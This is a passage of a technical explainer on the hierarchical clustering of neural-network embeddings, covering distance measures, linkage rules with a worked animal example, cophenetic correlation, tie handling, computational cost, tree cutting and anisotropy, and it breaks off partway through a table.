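# Hierarchical clustering of learned embeddings: what a dendrogram shows about a network's representations

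## What does it mean to cluster a network's representations?

Hierarchical clustering is a statistical method for arranging items in a tree. It joins the most similar items first, then merges the groups into larger, looser ones until everything meets at the root. Biologists have long drawn such trees for species, and since the late 1980s researchers have also drawn them for the representations inside artificial neural networks. They give a trained network a set of inputs, such as words or photographs, record the list of numbers it computes for each, and cluster the lists by similarity. The branches often match familiar categories. In an early tree by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, for example, nouns fell on one side and verbs on the other. Such a match may mean that the network has learned those categories, but the tree alone is not enough to establish it.

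### From an input to a vector

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, or vector, and computes a new one from it. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes a network by cutting the stack at some layer. Everything below the cut maps the input to a vector of activations, and everything above it maps that vector to the output. The vector at the cut is a *hidden state*. An input has a hidden state at every inner layer, so a network has a separate tree for each inner layer and set of inputs.

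Cutting the network at a hidden layer also makes it plausible that similarity between vectors means something, because the layers above the cut receive only the hidden state. If photographs of two different terriers are both to be labeled "dog", their vectors have to start leading to that label at some layer, and a simple way for training to achieve this is to move them close together. Closeness depends on what the task requires, so training tends to push apart the vectors of two pictures that need different labels, even if the pictures look alike to a person.

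*Embedding* is the broader term and covers any vector a network uses to represent an input, a word or a class. The Stanford lecture slides *Embeddings* (Boyd and Syed, 2025) list songs, DNA sequences and zip codes among the things people embed, using two or three numbers per item for plotting and a thousand or more for AI work. The slides give the goal as making two vectors close if and only if the objects they represent are similar, and note that closeness is measured while similarity is a human judgment. Much of the trouble with reading dendrograms arises because the clustering method uses only measured closeness, so the reader has to judge whether the grouped items are similar.

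Language models need an extra step because words are not numbers. The model starts from an embedding table, which has one row of learned numbers for each entry in its vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example from *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the phrase "Thanks for all the" becomes the vocabulary numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model looks up those four rows. These vectors then pass through 12 to 96 or more layers, called blocks. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that each block adds something to the vector at each position, so a late hidden state is the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added up to that point.

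Some of those additions bring in information from other words. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence about walking along a pond that ends with the word "bank", where "pond" makes clear that "bank" doesn't mean a financial institution. The row for "bank" is the same in that sentence as in one that has just mentioned a loan, but later hidden states can differ because the blocks have added information from the preceding words.

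Linguists have a pair of terms that helps here. A *type* is a word as such, and a *token* is one occurrence of it in context. The embedding table holds one vector per type, while hidden states come one per token. (Computer scientists often say "token" for both, which makes some papers harder to read than they need to be.)

Getting a single leaf for "dog" from a thousand hidden states requires reducing them to one vector, usually their average, the *centroid*. The same goes for classes of images. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors of each class's training examples before clustering, so a dataset with ten classes yields a tree with ten leaves. Averaging over many examples makes the leaves stable, but it discards information about how the examples are spread out. One tight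 group of vectors can have the same centroid as two groups with empty space between them.

### Why words in similar contexts end up close

Theorists have explained in some detail what pushes language models toward similar vectors. The explanation builds on the distributional hypothesis, an old idea that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, someone who reads about "ongchoi" being sauteed with garlic and served over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts.

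Training a language model rewards something similar. The last step of the computation gives each candidate word *v* a probability proportional to exp(*E*ᵥ · *h*), where *h* is the final hidden state, *E*ᵥ is the word's output vector (in many models, its row of the embedding table), and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Two contexts with the same likely next words can therefore share an *h*, and two words that fit the same contexts can share an *E*ᵥ.

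*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyses how a network represents contexts. It assumes a very flexible network, trained until the error can fall no further. Under those assumptions, the representations of contexts that allow the same set of next words come to point in the same direction, even if the words follow with different frequencies. A four-layer model with a vocabulary of 104 words showed the predicted pattern. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) does the same for words. It shows that if prediction is accurate, the distance between two words' embeddings has to track the difference between the contexts in which they appear. The guarantee is weaker for rare words, so their positions in a tree are less reliable. In Wang's simulation, which had 16 groups of words that were not labelled for the model, the rank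 correlation between the two kinds of distance was 0.79, a close match that still allows some words to have unexpected neighbours.

### How far apart are two vectors?

Most of the literature uses one of three distance measures. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between two vectors, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. *Cosine distance* is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, 1 − (*x* · *y*)/(|*x*| |*y*|), where |*x*| is the length of *x*. It is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for vectors at a right angle and 2 for vectors in opposite directions, and it does not depend on the vectors' lengths. *Correlation distance* is the cosine distance after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries.

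The choice can change the answer completely. Jurafsky and Martin count how often certain words appear near "data" and near "computer" in Wikipedia. The counts are (1683, 1670) for "digital", (3982, 3325) for "information" and (8, 2) for "cherry". Treating each pair of counts as a two-dimensional vector gives these distances:

| Pair | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| digital, information | 2833 | 0.004 | 0 |
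| digital, cherry | 2364 | 0.14 | 0 |
| information, cherry | 5180 | 0.10 | 0 |

"Digital" is closer to "cherry" than to "information" in straight-line distance, because "information" has much larger counts and its point therefore lies far from the origin. Cosine distance ignores how far points are from the origin and puts "digital" closer to "information", as most people would want.

The column of zeros appears because each word has only two counts. Subtracting the mean from two numbers always leaves a number and its negative, so the correlation distance between any two such vectors is 0 or 2, or undefined if either vector's entries are equal. Adding a third count, the number of times each word appears near "pie", fixes this. That count is 442 for "cherry" and 5 each for "digital" and "information". The correlation distance is then 0.01 between "digital" and "information" and 2.00 between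 "digital" and "cherry". Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and Boyd and Syed note that their mean is often close to zero, which makes correlation and cosine distance nearly the same.

### Reading a dendrogram

*Agglomerative clustering* builds the tree from the bottom up. Each item starts as its own cluster, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. A rule called the *linkage* defines the distance between clusters with several members. Complete linkage, a common choice, uses the distance between the two members, one from each cluster, that are farthest apart.

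A *dendrogram* is the tree diagram that records the merges. Its leaves are the items, and each merge is drawn as a bracket whose height shows the distance at which it happened. The same three vectors can produce different trees under different distance measures. In the cosine column above, "digital" and "information" join at 0.004, and "cherry" joins them at 0.14 under complete linkage. In the Euclidean column, "digital" and "cherry" join first, at 2364, and "information" joins them at 5180.

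Read from the top down, each merge is a split of one group into two. To get a list of groups, an analyst cuts the tree at some height and groups the items that merge below that height. Cutting the cosine tree at 0.05 puts "digital" and "information" in one group and leaves "cherry" alone, while cutting at 0.2 puts all three in one group. The method doesn't determine where to cut, but analysts usually take a long range of heights without merges as a hint that a cut there would be natural.

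Beginners tend to misread the order of the leaves. The two branches below any join can be swapped without changing the tree, so two neighboring leaves can belong to different main branches. The distance between two items in the tree is the height at which their branches first meet.

In *Hierarchical Clustering*, a set of Princeton course notes, Adams clusters professional basketball players by per-game statistics such as assists and rebounds. One subtree holds centers and power forwards, with Paul Pierce as the exception, and a messier one holds the guards. Kevin Durant and LeBron James are outliers. The data did not include positions, which Adams recognised afterwards from his own knowledge of basketball. In dendrograms of a network's representations, too, the branch names nearly always come from someone who looked at the leaves.

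### What analysts hope to find

The most attractive use of clustering is to discover a category that nobody specified. In *Interpreting hierarchical organisation of speaker embeddings*, Xu, Wang and Plumbley (2026) took a network trained only on speaker identity and clustered its embeddings of four-second clips from 40 people. Near the top of the tree, one branch held the women and another the men. Xu and colleagues score each match by the lower of two fractions: the share of the branch that belongs to the category and the share of the category that is in the branch. The two branches scored 0.9993 and 0.9994.

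Analysts also look for sub-categories lower in the tree. In the speaker tree, one branch matched Indian men at 0.996 and another matched American women at 0.87. Other labels fit badly. The best label for one branch, "Irish men", scored only 0.09, and 61 per cent of the clips in the branch for Norwegian women came from other speakers, many of them British women. The 40 speakers covered 13 combinations of nationality and gender, or about three people per combination, so a branch that seems to represent a nationality may only represent a few individual voices.

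A dendrogram can also group classes that seem unrelated. Schwalbe and colleagues clustered ten classes of photographs with SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, and found bird and deer on the same branch. Their automatic naming step labelled the branch "avifaunal", a word that applies only to birds. The photographs may share outdoor backgrounds, but the tree doesn't show why the classes were grouped. Schwalbe and colleagues also mention that a model might group men and women by their hair before it groups them as people, which a developer would want to know before release.

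### Three questions about one tree

People often conflate three questions that a dendrogram may be used to answer: whether the vectors form nested groups, whether training produced those groups, and whether the network uses them. Each question needs its own evidence, because a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next.

Hierarchical clustering returns a tree for any input, even randomly scattered points, so the tree alone does not show that the vectors lie in nested groups. The evidence is stronger if the merge heights closely match the original distances and if the same splits appear with new examples and after small changes to the data. Agreement with known labels also helps, provided the analyst chose the labels before seeing the tree.

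Even real groups may reflect differences that were already in the data. Men's and women's voices differ in pitch, on average, before any network processes them, so a gender split in speaker embeddings might owe little to training. The standard check is an *untrained baseline*, which repeats the analysis on the same architecture with random weights. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes a comparison of this sort for pictures of everyday objects. Models trained on unlabeled images formed distinct clusters that followed human categories, while the vectors of untrained models showed no visible structure. This is fair evidence that training produced the clusters in those models, but other networks and categories need their own baselines.

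It is hardest to show that the network uses the structure in the tree. Consider a two-layer network whose hidden state is *h* = *W*₁*x* and whose output is *W*₂*h*. If we multiply the first number of every hidden state by 100 and have the second layer divide it by 100, the outputs stay the same. But the distances between hidden states change enormously, and the tree now depends almost entirely on that one number. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that any invertible matrix can replace the factor of 100, so networks that do the same task can have widely different internal similarity structure. In practice there is less freedom, since the same paper shows that two such networks trained on the same data from small random weights end up with identical similarity structure. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows the converse for two-layer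 linear networks, that the same hidden representations can support different functions.

Neither the tree nor the behaviour determines the other, so evidence that the network uses a grouping has to come from intervening on the hidden states and observing how the output changes. For the speaker network, that would mean erasing the difference between the male and female branches from the embeddings and measuring how much worse the network becomes at recognising individual speakers.

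## How does complete linkage turn distances into a tree?

A clustering program doesn't need the vectors themselves. It needs the distance between every pair of items, and everything in the finished tree comes from that table and the linkage rule. Suppose that a network's embeddings of five animals lie at the following distances from one another (an invented example, small enough to work through by hand):

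| | eagle | bat | mouse | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| eagle | | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| bat | | | 5 | 6 |
| mouse | | | | 2 |

The sparrow is close to the eagle, and the mouse is close to the dog. The bat is closest to the eagle, but it is farther from the sparrow than from the mouse or the dog. The choice of linkage determines where the bat joins the tree.

### The procedure, step by step

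Müllner (2011), in *Modern hierarchical, agglomerative clustering algorithms*, sets out the procedure that standard statistical software follows. Starting from single items, the program repeats three steps until one cluster is left:

1. Find the two clusters with the smallest distance between them.
2. Merge them, and record that distance as the height of the merge.
3. Work out the distance from the new cluster to each of the others.

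The linkage rule matters only in step 3. Under complete linkage, which goes by the farthest pair of members, the distance between clusters *A* and *B* is

*D*(*A*, *B*) = max *d*(*a*, *b*), over all *a* in *A* and *b* in *B*

The smallest distance in the animal table is the 2 between the mouse and the dog, so they merge at height 2. The distance from this new cluster to the sparrow is the larger of 9 and 10, which is 10. The cluster is 9 from the eagle and 6 from the bat. The smallest remaining distance is the 3 between the sparrow and the eagle, so they merge at height 3.

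Three clusters are left. The bat is 7 from the birds, which is its distance to the sparrow, and 6 from the mouse and dog, which is its distance to the dog, so it joins the mouse and dog at height 6. The birds join the other three animals last, at height 10, the distance between the sparrow and the dog.

A zoologist would like this tree, since bats are mammals. But single linkage, which uses the smallest distance between members where complete linkage uses the largest, gives a different answer. So does average linkage, which uses the mean of all the distances between members. All three rules begin with the same two merges and then face these distances:

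| Linkage | bat to birds | bat to mouse and dog | birds to mouse and dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Single | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 9 |

Single linkage merges the bat with the birds at height 4 and has its root at height 5. Average linkage produces a tie at 5.5, so either merge is allowed.

The linkage rules produce different trees from the same ten distances. *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (2025) treats such disagreement as typical of linkage rules in general. An analyst who concludes from one complete-linkage tree that a network groups bats with mammals may be reporting a property of complete linkage.

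### Centroid linkage, Ward linkage and a shared formula

Two other common rules work with centroids. Let cluster *A* have *m* members and centroid *p*, and let cluster *B* have *n* members and centroid *q*. The five rules are then:

| Linkage | Distance between *A* and *B* |
|---|---|
| Single | smallest *d*(*a*, *b*) |
| Complete | largest *d*(*a*, *b*) |
| Average | sum of all *d*(*a*, *b*), divided by *mn* |
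| Centroid | straight-line distance from *p* to *q* |
| Ward | √(2*mn*/(*m* + *n*)) times the straight-line distance from *p* to *q* |

Ward linkage chooses the merge that adds the least to the total squared distance between items and the centroids of their clusters. For two single items, the merge distance is their ordinary distance. For two clusters of 50 items each, it is about seven times the distance between their centroids. Large clusters therefore tend to merge later than small ones, which fits the remark by Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*, that this rule produces more balanced trees.

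Single, complete and average linkage accept any kind of distance, while the centroid and Ward rules assume squared Euclidean distances, as *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023) explains. The distances in the animal table aren't Euclidean. The sparrow and the bat are 7 apart, which is exactly the sum of their distances to the eagle, so the eagle would have to lie on the straight line between them. It would then be about 6.7 from the mouse, but the distance in the table is 8. Software would still return a Ward tree for these numbers, but the heights would no longer have their intended meaning.

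All five rules fit a single formula, which Lance and Williams published in the 1960s. When clusters *I* and *J* merge, the distance from the result to any other cluster *K* is

*d*(*IJ*, *K*) = αᵢ *d*(*I*, *K*) + αⱼ *d*(*J*, *K*) + β *d*(*I*, *J*) + γ |*d*(*I*, *K*) − *d*(*J*, *K*)|

The coefficients depend on the rule and sometimes on the cluster sizes, written here as *i*, *j* and *k*:

| Linkage | αᵢ | αⱼ | β | γ |
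|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Complete | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
| Average | *i*/(*i*+*j*) | *j*/(*i*+*j*) | 0 | 0 |
| Centroid | *i*/(*i*+*j*) | *j*/(*i*+*j*) | −*ij*/(*i*+*j*)² | 0 |
| Ward | (*i*+*k*)/(*i*+*j*+*k*) | (*j*+*k*)/(*i*+*j*+*k*) | −*k*/(*i*+*j*+*k*) | 0 |

For centroid and Ward linkage, every *d* in the formula is a squared distance. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (2011) credits Wishart with adding Ward's rule to the scheme in 1969.

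The bat is 7 from the sparrow and 4 from the eagle. Under complete linkage, the formula gives its distance to the cluster of two birds as 3.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 7, the larger of the two. Changing the sign of γ gives 3.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 4, the smaller. The program can compute each update from three distances and three cluster sizes, so it never has to go back to the individual members of a cluster.

Gagolewski, Cena and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Clustering with OWA-based Linkages, the Lance–Williams Formula, and Dendrogram Inversions*, describe single, complete and average linkage as weighted averages of the sorted distances between two clusters' points. Complete linkage puts all the weight on the largest distance, single linkage puts it all on the smallest, and average linkage spreads it evenly. Many other weightings are possible, such as the median or the mean of the few smallest distances,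 but only these three rules fit the Lance–Williams formula in the two broad families of weightings they examined.

### Compact clusters, chains and inversions

In complete linkage, if two items meet at height *h* or lower, the distance between them is at most *h*. Cutting the tree at 6 therefore yields groups in which no two members are more than 6 apart. The Stanford NLP Group describes this using a graph that links all points up to a given distance apart. In this graph, complete linkage builds cliques, in which every member is linked to every other, while single linkage builds connected components, in which a path of links between two members is enough.

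This makes complete linkage attractive for reading branches as categories, because a branch can't include very different items at a low height. It also makes the rule sensitive to outliers. For example, if five items lie on a line at 0, 3.5, 5, 6 and 7.2, most people would see a group of four and a stray at 0. Complete linkage first merges 5 with 6, then adds 7.2 at height 2.2. The item at 3.5 is now 3.7 from the far end of that group but 3.5 from the stray, so it merges with the stray. Its nearest neighbor, 1.5 away, ends up on the other side of the root. Without the stray, the other four items form the expected group. Single and average linkage both recover that group even with the stray included.

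The height of the root in a complete-linkage tree always equals the largest distance in the table, so a single unusual photograph or rare word can stretch the top of the diagram.

Single linkage has the opposite weakness. Ten items spaced one unit apart on a line all merge at height 1, even though the two ends are 9 units apart. The Stanford NLP Group calls this *chaining* and attributes both methods' weaknesses to judging each merge by one pair of items. In a network's embeddings, a few animals that fall between birds and rodents might be enough to join the two groups at a low height. Average linkage is the usual compromise between single and complete linkage.

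Centroid linkage has a stranger defect, called an *inversion*, in which a merge happens below the one before it. Put three points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1.8). The first two are closest, so they merge at height 2. Their centroid is (1, 0), which is only 1.8 from the third point, so the next merge happens at height 1.8. The drawing folds back on itself, and a cut at height 1.9 no longer has a clear meaning. Gagolewski and colleagues show inversions in the iris data, a standard set of flower measurements. The centroid tree has two and the complete-linkage tree of the same flowers has none, although both separate the same three flowers from the rest at the root.

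Complete linkage can't produce an inversion, which is a merge at a smaller distance than an earlier one. The algorithm always merges the closest pair of clusters, so every other cluster is at least that far from both members of the pair. The merged cluster's distance to any other cluster is the larger of its two members' distances, so it can't be smaller than the distance at which they merged. Single, average and Ward linkage don't produce inversions either.

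### How faithfully does the tree keep the distances?

The height at which two items first fall into the same cluster is their *cophenetic distance*. The University of Washington's textbook chapter *hierarchical cluster analysis* warns that it need not be the actual distance between them, and the animals show how large the difference can get:

| Pair | Original | Complete | Single |
|---|---|---|---|
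| sparrow, eagle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| sparrow, bat | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| sparrow, mouse | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| sparrow, dog | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| eagle, bat | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| eagle, mouse | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| eagle, dog | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| bat, mouse | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| bat, dog | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| mouse, dog | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Complete linkage keeps or raises each distance, whereas single linkage keeps or lowers it. The largest error in the complete-linkage tree is for the eagle and the bat, whose distance rises from 4 to 10. From the tree alone, a reader would think that the bat resembled the eagle no more than the dog resembles the sparrow.

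Some distortion is unavoidable because cophenetic distances obey a stricter rule than ordinary ones. For any three items *x*, *y* and *z*, a tree without inversions satisfies the *ultrametric inequality*:

*t*(*x*, *z*) ≤ max(*t*(*x*, *y*), *t*(*y*, *z*))

In other words, the two largest of the three distances must be equal. Sparrow, eagle and bat have cophenetic distances of 3, 10 and 10 under complete linkage and 3, 4 and 4 under single linkage. Their original distances are 3, 4 and 7, which break the rule by 3. Every set of three animals in the table breaks it. The sets without the bat all break it by 1, while five of the six that include the bat break it by 2 or 3, so the bat is the main reason a tree fits these animals badly.

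If the original distances satisfied the inequality, single, complete and average linkage would all reproduce them exactly. Disagreement among the three is therefore an easily checked sign that the data aren't perfectly tree-like.

The standard measure of fit is the *cophenetic correlation*, the ordinary correlation between the original distances *d* and the cophenetic distances *t* across all pairs:

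*c* = Σ(*d* − *d̄*)(*t* − *t̄*) / √(Σ(*d* − *d̄*)² · Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²)

The bars denote means, which are 6.3 for the original distances, 7.7 for the complete-linkage tree and 4.3 for the single-linkage tree. The results are:

- Complete linkage: 63.9 / √(68.1 × 92.1) ≈ 0.81
- Single linkage: 21.1 / √(68.1 × 10.1) ≈ 0.80

The two trees fit the distances almost equally well but place the bat differently. With average linkage, the bat joins either the birds or the mammals, depending on how the analyst breaks a tie. Both versions have a root at 7.83 and a cophenetic correlation of 0.811. This correlation measures how well a tree preserves the distances in the table. It can't settle where the bat belongs, and a difference of 0.01 between two linkages is a poor reason to prefer one of them.

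The measure is useful for rejecting bad trees. *A complete, multi-level conformational clustering of antibody complementarity-determining regions*, a study of the shapes of antibody loops, avoided single linkage because of chaining and built both an average-linkage and a complete-linkage tree for each dataset. It discarded any tree with a correlation below 0.6, a threshold that all the bat trees meet. When both trees for a dataset passed, it compared them on other criteria.

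### Ties

Averaging creates new values, so a tie like the bat's can arise even when the original table has no ties that affect a merge. The only repeated distance among the animals is 9, which is never the smallest at any step. Fernández and Gómez (2008), in *Solving Non-uniqueness in Agglomerative Hierarchical Clustering Using Multidendrograms*, give an example with four items in which average linkage permits three trees. The fourth item joins last in two of them, but in the third it joins its neighbor early, and a reader who saw only that tree would draw the wrong conclusion about which items are closest.

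According to Fernández and Gómez, complete linkage is more prone to ties than other methods because it reuses the original distances rather than creating new values. Ties are common in binary or whole-number data and also occur in continuous data recorded at low precision. Embeddings with hundreds of decimal entries should rarely produce exact ties, though heavy rounding could create them.

Many programs break ties arbitrarily, for instance by input order, without warning the user. Shuffling the items and rerunning the analysis is a simple way to check whether this affects the tree. Fernández and Gómez propose merging all the tied clusters at once and drawing the result as a band instead of a line. For the animals, their method under average linkage would merge three clusters at once (the birds, the bat, and the mouse with the dog), with a band from 5.5 to 9. That seems the most accurate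 way to draw this table, since the distances don't determine which two of these clusters should merge first.

Near-ties are a bigger problem for embeddings than exact ties, and no tie-breaking method detects them. Average linkage would put the bat with the mouse and dog if the eagle–bat distance were 4.1 instead of 4, but with the birds if it were 3.9.

### What every tree has, whatever the data

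Each merge reduces the number of clusters by one, so *n* items always give *n* − 1 merges. The ten photograph classes that Schwalbe and colleagues clustered gave nine merges, as would ten lists of random numbers. Any information is in which items merge and at what heights, and the heights hold far less than the original table of distances. A thousand items have 499,500 pairwise distances, but their tree has at most 999 different heights.

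Because the two branches below each merge can swap places, a tree with *n* leaves has 2ⁿ⁻¹ valid left-to-right orders of its leaves. That is 16 for the five animals and about 550 billion for a tree with 40 leaves. In two of the 16 orders for the complete-linkage tree, the sparrow is next to the dog, although they are the two most distant animals in the table. Müllner notes that a drawn dendrogram can contain information, such as this order, that isn't in the clustering result.

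### What it costs

A table for *n* items holds *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that is about 1.25 billion distances, or 10 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A program that follows the three steps literally also searches all the remaining distances before every merge, which takes roughly *n*³/6 comparisons in total, or 21 trillion for the same vocabulary. Clustering centroids avoids most of this storage and computation, because a thousand class centroids have fewer than half a million distances between them, however many photographs were averaged to produce them.

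Faster algorithms give the same tree with less searching. The *nearest-neighbor chain* algorithm starts at any item, moves to its nearest neighbor, then to that neighbor's nearest neighbor, and continues until it reaches two clusters that are each other's nearest neighbors. It merges them immediately, even if a closer pair exists elsewhere.

Starting from the sparrow, the algorithm finds the eagle, whose nearest neighbor is the sparrow, and merges the two at 3. Starting again from the bat, it moves to the mouse and then to the dog, and merges the mouse and dog at 2. It then returns to the bat, whose nearest cluster is now the mouse and dog, merges them at 6, and makes the final merge at 10. Sorting the merges by height gives the same tree as before. The shortcut works because merging two other clusters can't produce one that is closer to the bat than the nearer of the two was. Centroid linkage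 lacks this property for the same reason that it produces inversions.

Müllner recommends the nearest-neighbor chain for complete, average and Ward linkage, where its running time grows with *n*² instead of *n*³. For single linkage he recommends an algorithm based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects all the items, and for centroid linkage a general-purpose algorithm of his own. His free package *fastcluster* provides fast versions in R and Python. He also points out that many authors cite CLINK, an algorithm Defays published in 1977, as a fast method for complete linkage, but it doesn't compute complete linkage under the usual definition and may produce a different tree.

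Any exact method needs at least on the order of *n*² time when the input is a table of distances, because any entry might affect the result, so the program has to read them all. That limit doesn't apply when the input is vectors, but the usual shortcuts for finding neighbors lose their advantage quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and embeddings have hundreds or thousands.

Some researchers accept approximate trees instead. *Parallel Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering in Low Dimensions* (2025) allows any merge whose distance is within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest available. In the complete-linkage choice between 6 and 7 for the bat, ε = 0.2 would allow any merge up to 7.2, so the bat could join either cluster. Approximation is safest where the gaps between competing merges are large, which is also where different linkages tend to agree.

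### Where to cut

An analyst can choose a number of groups, *k*, instead of a cut height, and undo the top *k* − 1 merges. The complete-linkage tree of the animals has merges at 2, 3, 6 and 10. The longest gap is between 6 and 10, and a cut there gives two groups, with the bat among the mammals. The single-linkage tree has evenly spaced merges at 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it has no longest gap. The first tree seems to separate the groups much more clearly, even though both trees come from the same data. Complete linkage stretches the upper part of a tree and single linkage compresses it, so the rule of thumb about long gaps also depends on the linkage.

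There may also be no single cut height that recovers every group, even when all the groups are visible in the drawing. Suppose that terriers and spaniels each form a tight branch by height 1 and the two branches join at 3, while a looser branch of vehicles isn't complete until 4. The cut would have to be below 3 to separate terriers from spaniels, but above 4 to keep the vehicles together.

Langfelder, Zhang and Horvath (2009), in *Dynamic Tree Cut*, solve this by judging branches on their shape. The hybrid version of their method goes through the merges from the lowest to the highest. Whenever two branches meet, it tests whether each one qualifies as a cluster in its own right. A branch qualifies if it

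- has at least a minimum number of members,
- contains no merge above a maximum height,
- has a tight core, meaning that the average distance among its lowest-merged members is small,
- and joins the rest of the tree well above that average, so that there is a clear gap.

If both branches pass, the method closes them as separate clusters. Otherwise it combines them and moves up the tree. An optional last step uses the original distances to assign each leftover item to the nearest cluster, because the tree alone doesn't show which closed cluster is nearest.

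In a simulation with ten known groups, the hybrid method reached a Rand index of 0.97, meaning that it agreed with the true grouping on 97 per cent of pairs of items. Two fixed-height cuts reached 0.91 and 0.88. The inventors ran this comparison on data with the kind of complicated structure they designed the method for, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

The flexible cut also replaces one arbitrary number with several. Langfelder and colleagues state that their method has no built-in way to find an optimal partition. They leave users to choose the settings and to judge the resulting groups by outside evidence, such as the known functions of genes. Their defaults suit datasets with thousands of genes. The default minimum cluster size is 20, so no branch in a tree of ten class centroids could qualify as a cluster.

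## Which vectors and which distance should be clustered?

The decisions that matter most are which vectors to take from the network, how to average or adjust them, and how to measure the distance between them. Building the tree from those distances is mechanical. Two analysts who decide differently can get very different trees from the same network and the same fifty words without either making a mistake.

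### What the tree is a tree of

| Vectors | What the tree arranges |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Vocabulary entries, before any context |
| Output (unembedding) vectors | Vocabulary entries, by the contexts that predict them |
| Hidden states of single tokens | Occurrences of words, each in its own sentence |
| Last-token hidden states | Whole texts, in late layers largely by what comes next |
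| Mean-pooled hidden states | Whole texts, by the average over all their tokens |
| Word or class centroids | Words or classes, by their average in the chosen data |
| Probe directions | Concepts, by what separates each from everything else |

A model's input and output vectors can place different words close together, even when both match human judgments. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) studied Pythia and OLMo, two open language models with separate input and output embeddings. Both sets of embeddings matched human ratings of word similarity about equally well, but their correlation with each other was fairly low. Pythia's input embeddings also matched ratings of similarity (car and truck) better than ratings of relatedness (car and road), with correlations of 0.56 and 0.21. For GloVe, an older set of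 word vectors, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50, so a GloVe tree is more likely to group "road" with "car".

Input embeddings can also be a poor guide to what a network has learned. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, computed each token's embedding from a picture of its characters and kept it fixed during training. The embeddings clustered by token length, so a tree built from them would mostly group tokens by length. The models still learned to write coherent text, but the tree would not show what the later layers had learned about meaning.

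An analyst who clusters hidden states has to choose a layer. Early hidden states are still close to the input embedding, and late ones are close to the prediction. No single layer is correct, so it's best to show trees from several layers or to choose the layer before looking at any tree.

A text also has one hidden state per token, and the analyst has to reduce them to one vector. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text. Mean pooling averages over all the tokens, including early ones whose states reflect little of the text. *Lost in State Space* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average pairwise cosine of 0.9999, while the mean-pooled outputs averaged 0.453 and varied clearly between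 pairs.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that detects a concept from hidden states, and its weights form a vector that points toward the concept. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) fitted one such vector per image to separate a concept's pixels, such as those of a car, from the background. Clustering these vectors split cars into near, middle-distance and distant ones. A single vector for the whole dataset hides these groups, and they found that training on as few as 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller sub-concepts. However, each image's vector also reflects the background, so a cat on a sofa may get a different vector when a dog is beside it.

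### A shared offset

The vectors *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (4, 0) point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0. The cosine of *a* and *c* = (0, 1) is 0, so their distance is 1. Adding (10, 10) to all three vectors raises the cosine of *a* and *c* to 220/221, or 0.995, and makes every pair look nearly identical. It also changes the merge order: *a* is now 0.0045 from *c* and 0.0069 from *b*, so it merges first with *c* rather than with *b*.

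Adding the same vector to every item doesn't affect Euclidean distance, because the differences between items stay the same. Correlation distance removes such an offset only if it is equal in every coordinate, and real offsets vary from one coordinate to the next.

Language models often have large offsets. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines between random vectors of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers it examined. Researchers call this crowding into a narrow range of directions *anisotropy*. It can depend on the layer. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found it particularly strong in the last layers of XLSR-53, a 24-layer speech model.

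*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two checks that take a few lines of code per layer. One is the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs. The other is the mean-norm ratio, the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors:

MNR = |mean of *h*| / mean of |*h*|

A ratio near 1 means the vectors share a dominant direction, and a ratio near 0 means they spread out evenly around the origin.

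### A few dominant coordinates

A second problem can occur with or without an offset. Suppose four words have the vectors cat (10, 1), kitten (−10, 1), car (10, −1) and truck (−10, −1), where the second coordinate separates animals from vehicles and the first reflects something irrelevant. The vectors average to zero, but cat is 20 from kitten and 2 from car in Euclidean distance, and 1.98 and 0.02 in cosine distance. The large first coordinate determines the tree under both measures.

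Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured both problems in 19 models. A selection shows that they don't always go together:

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
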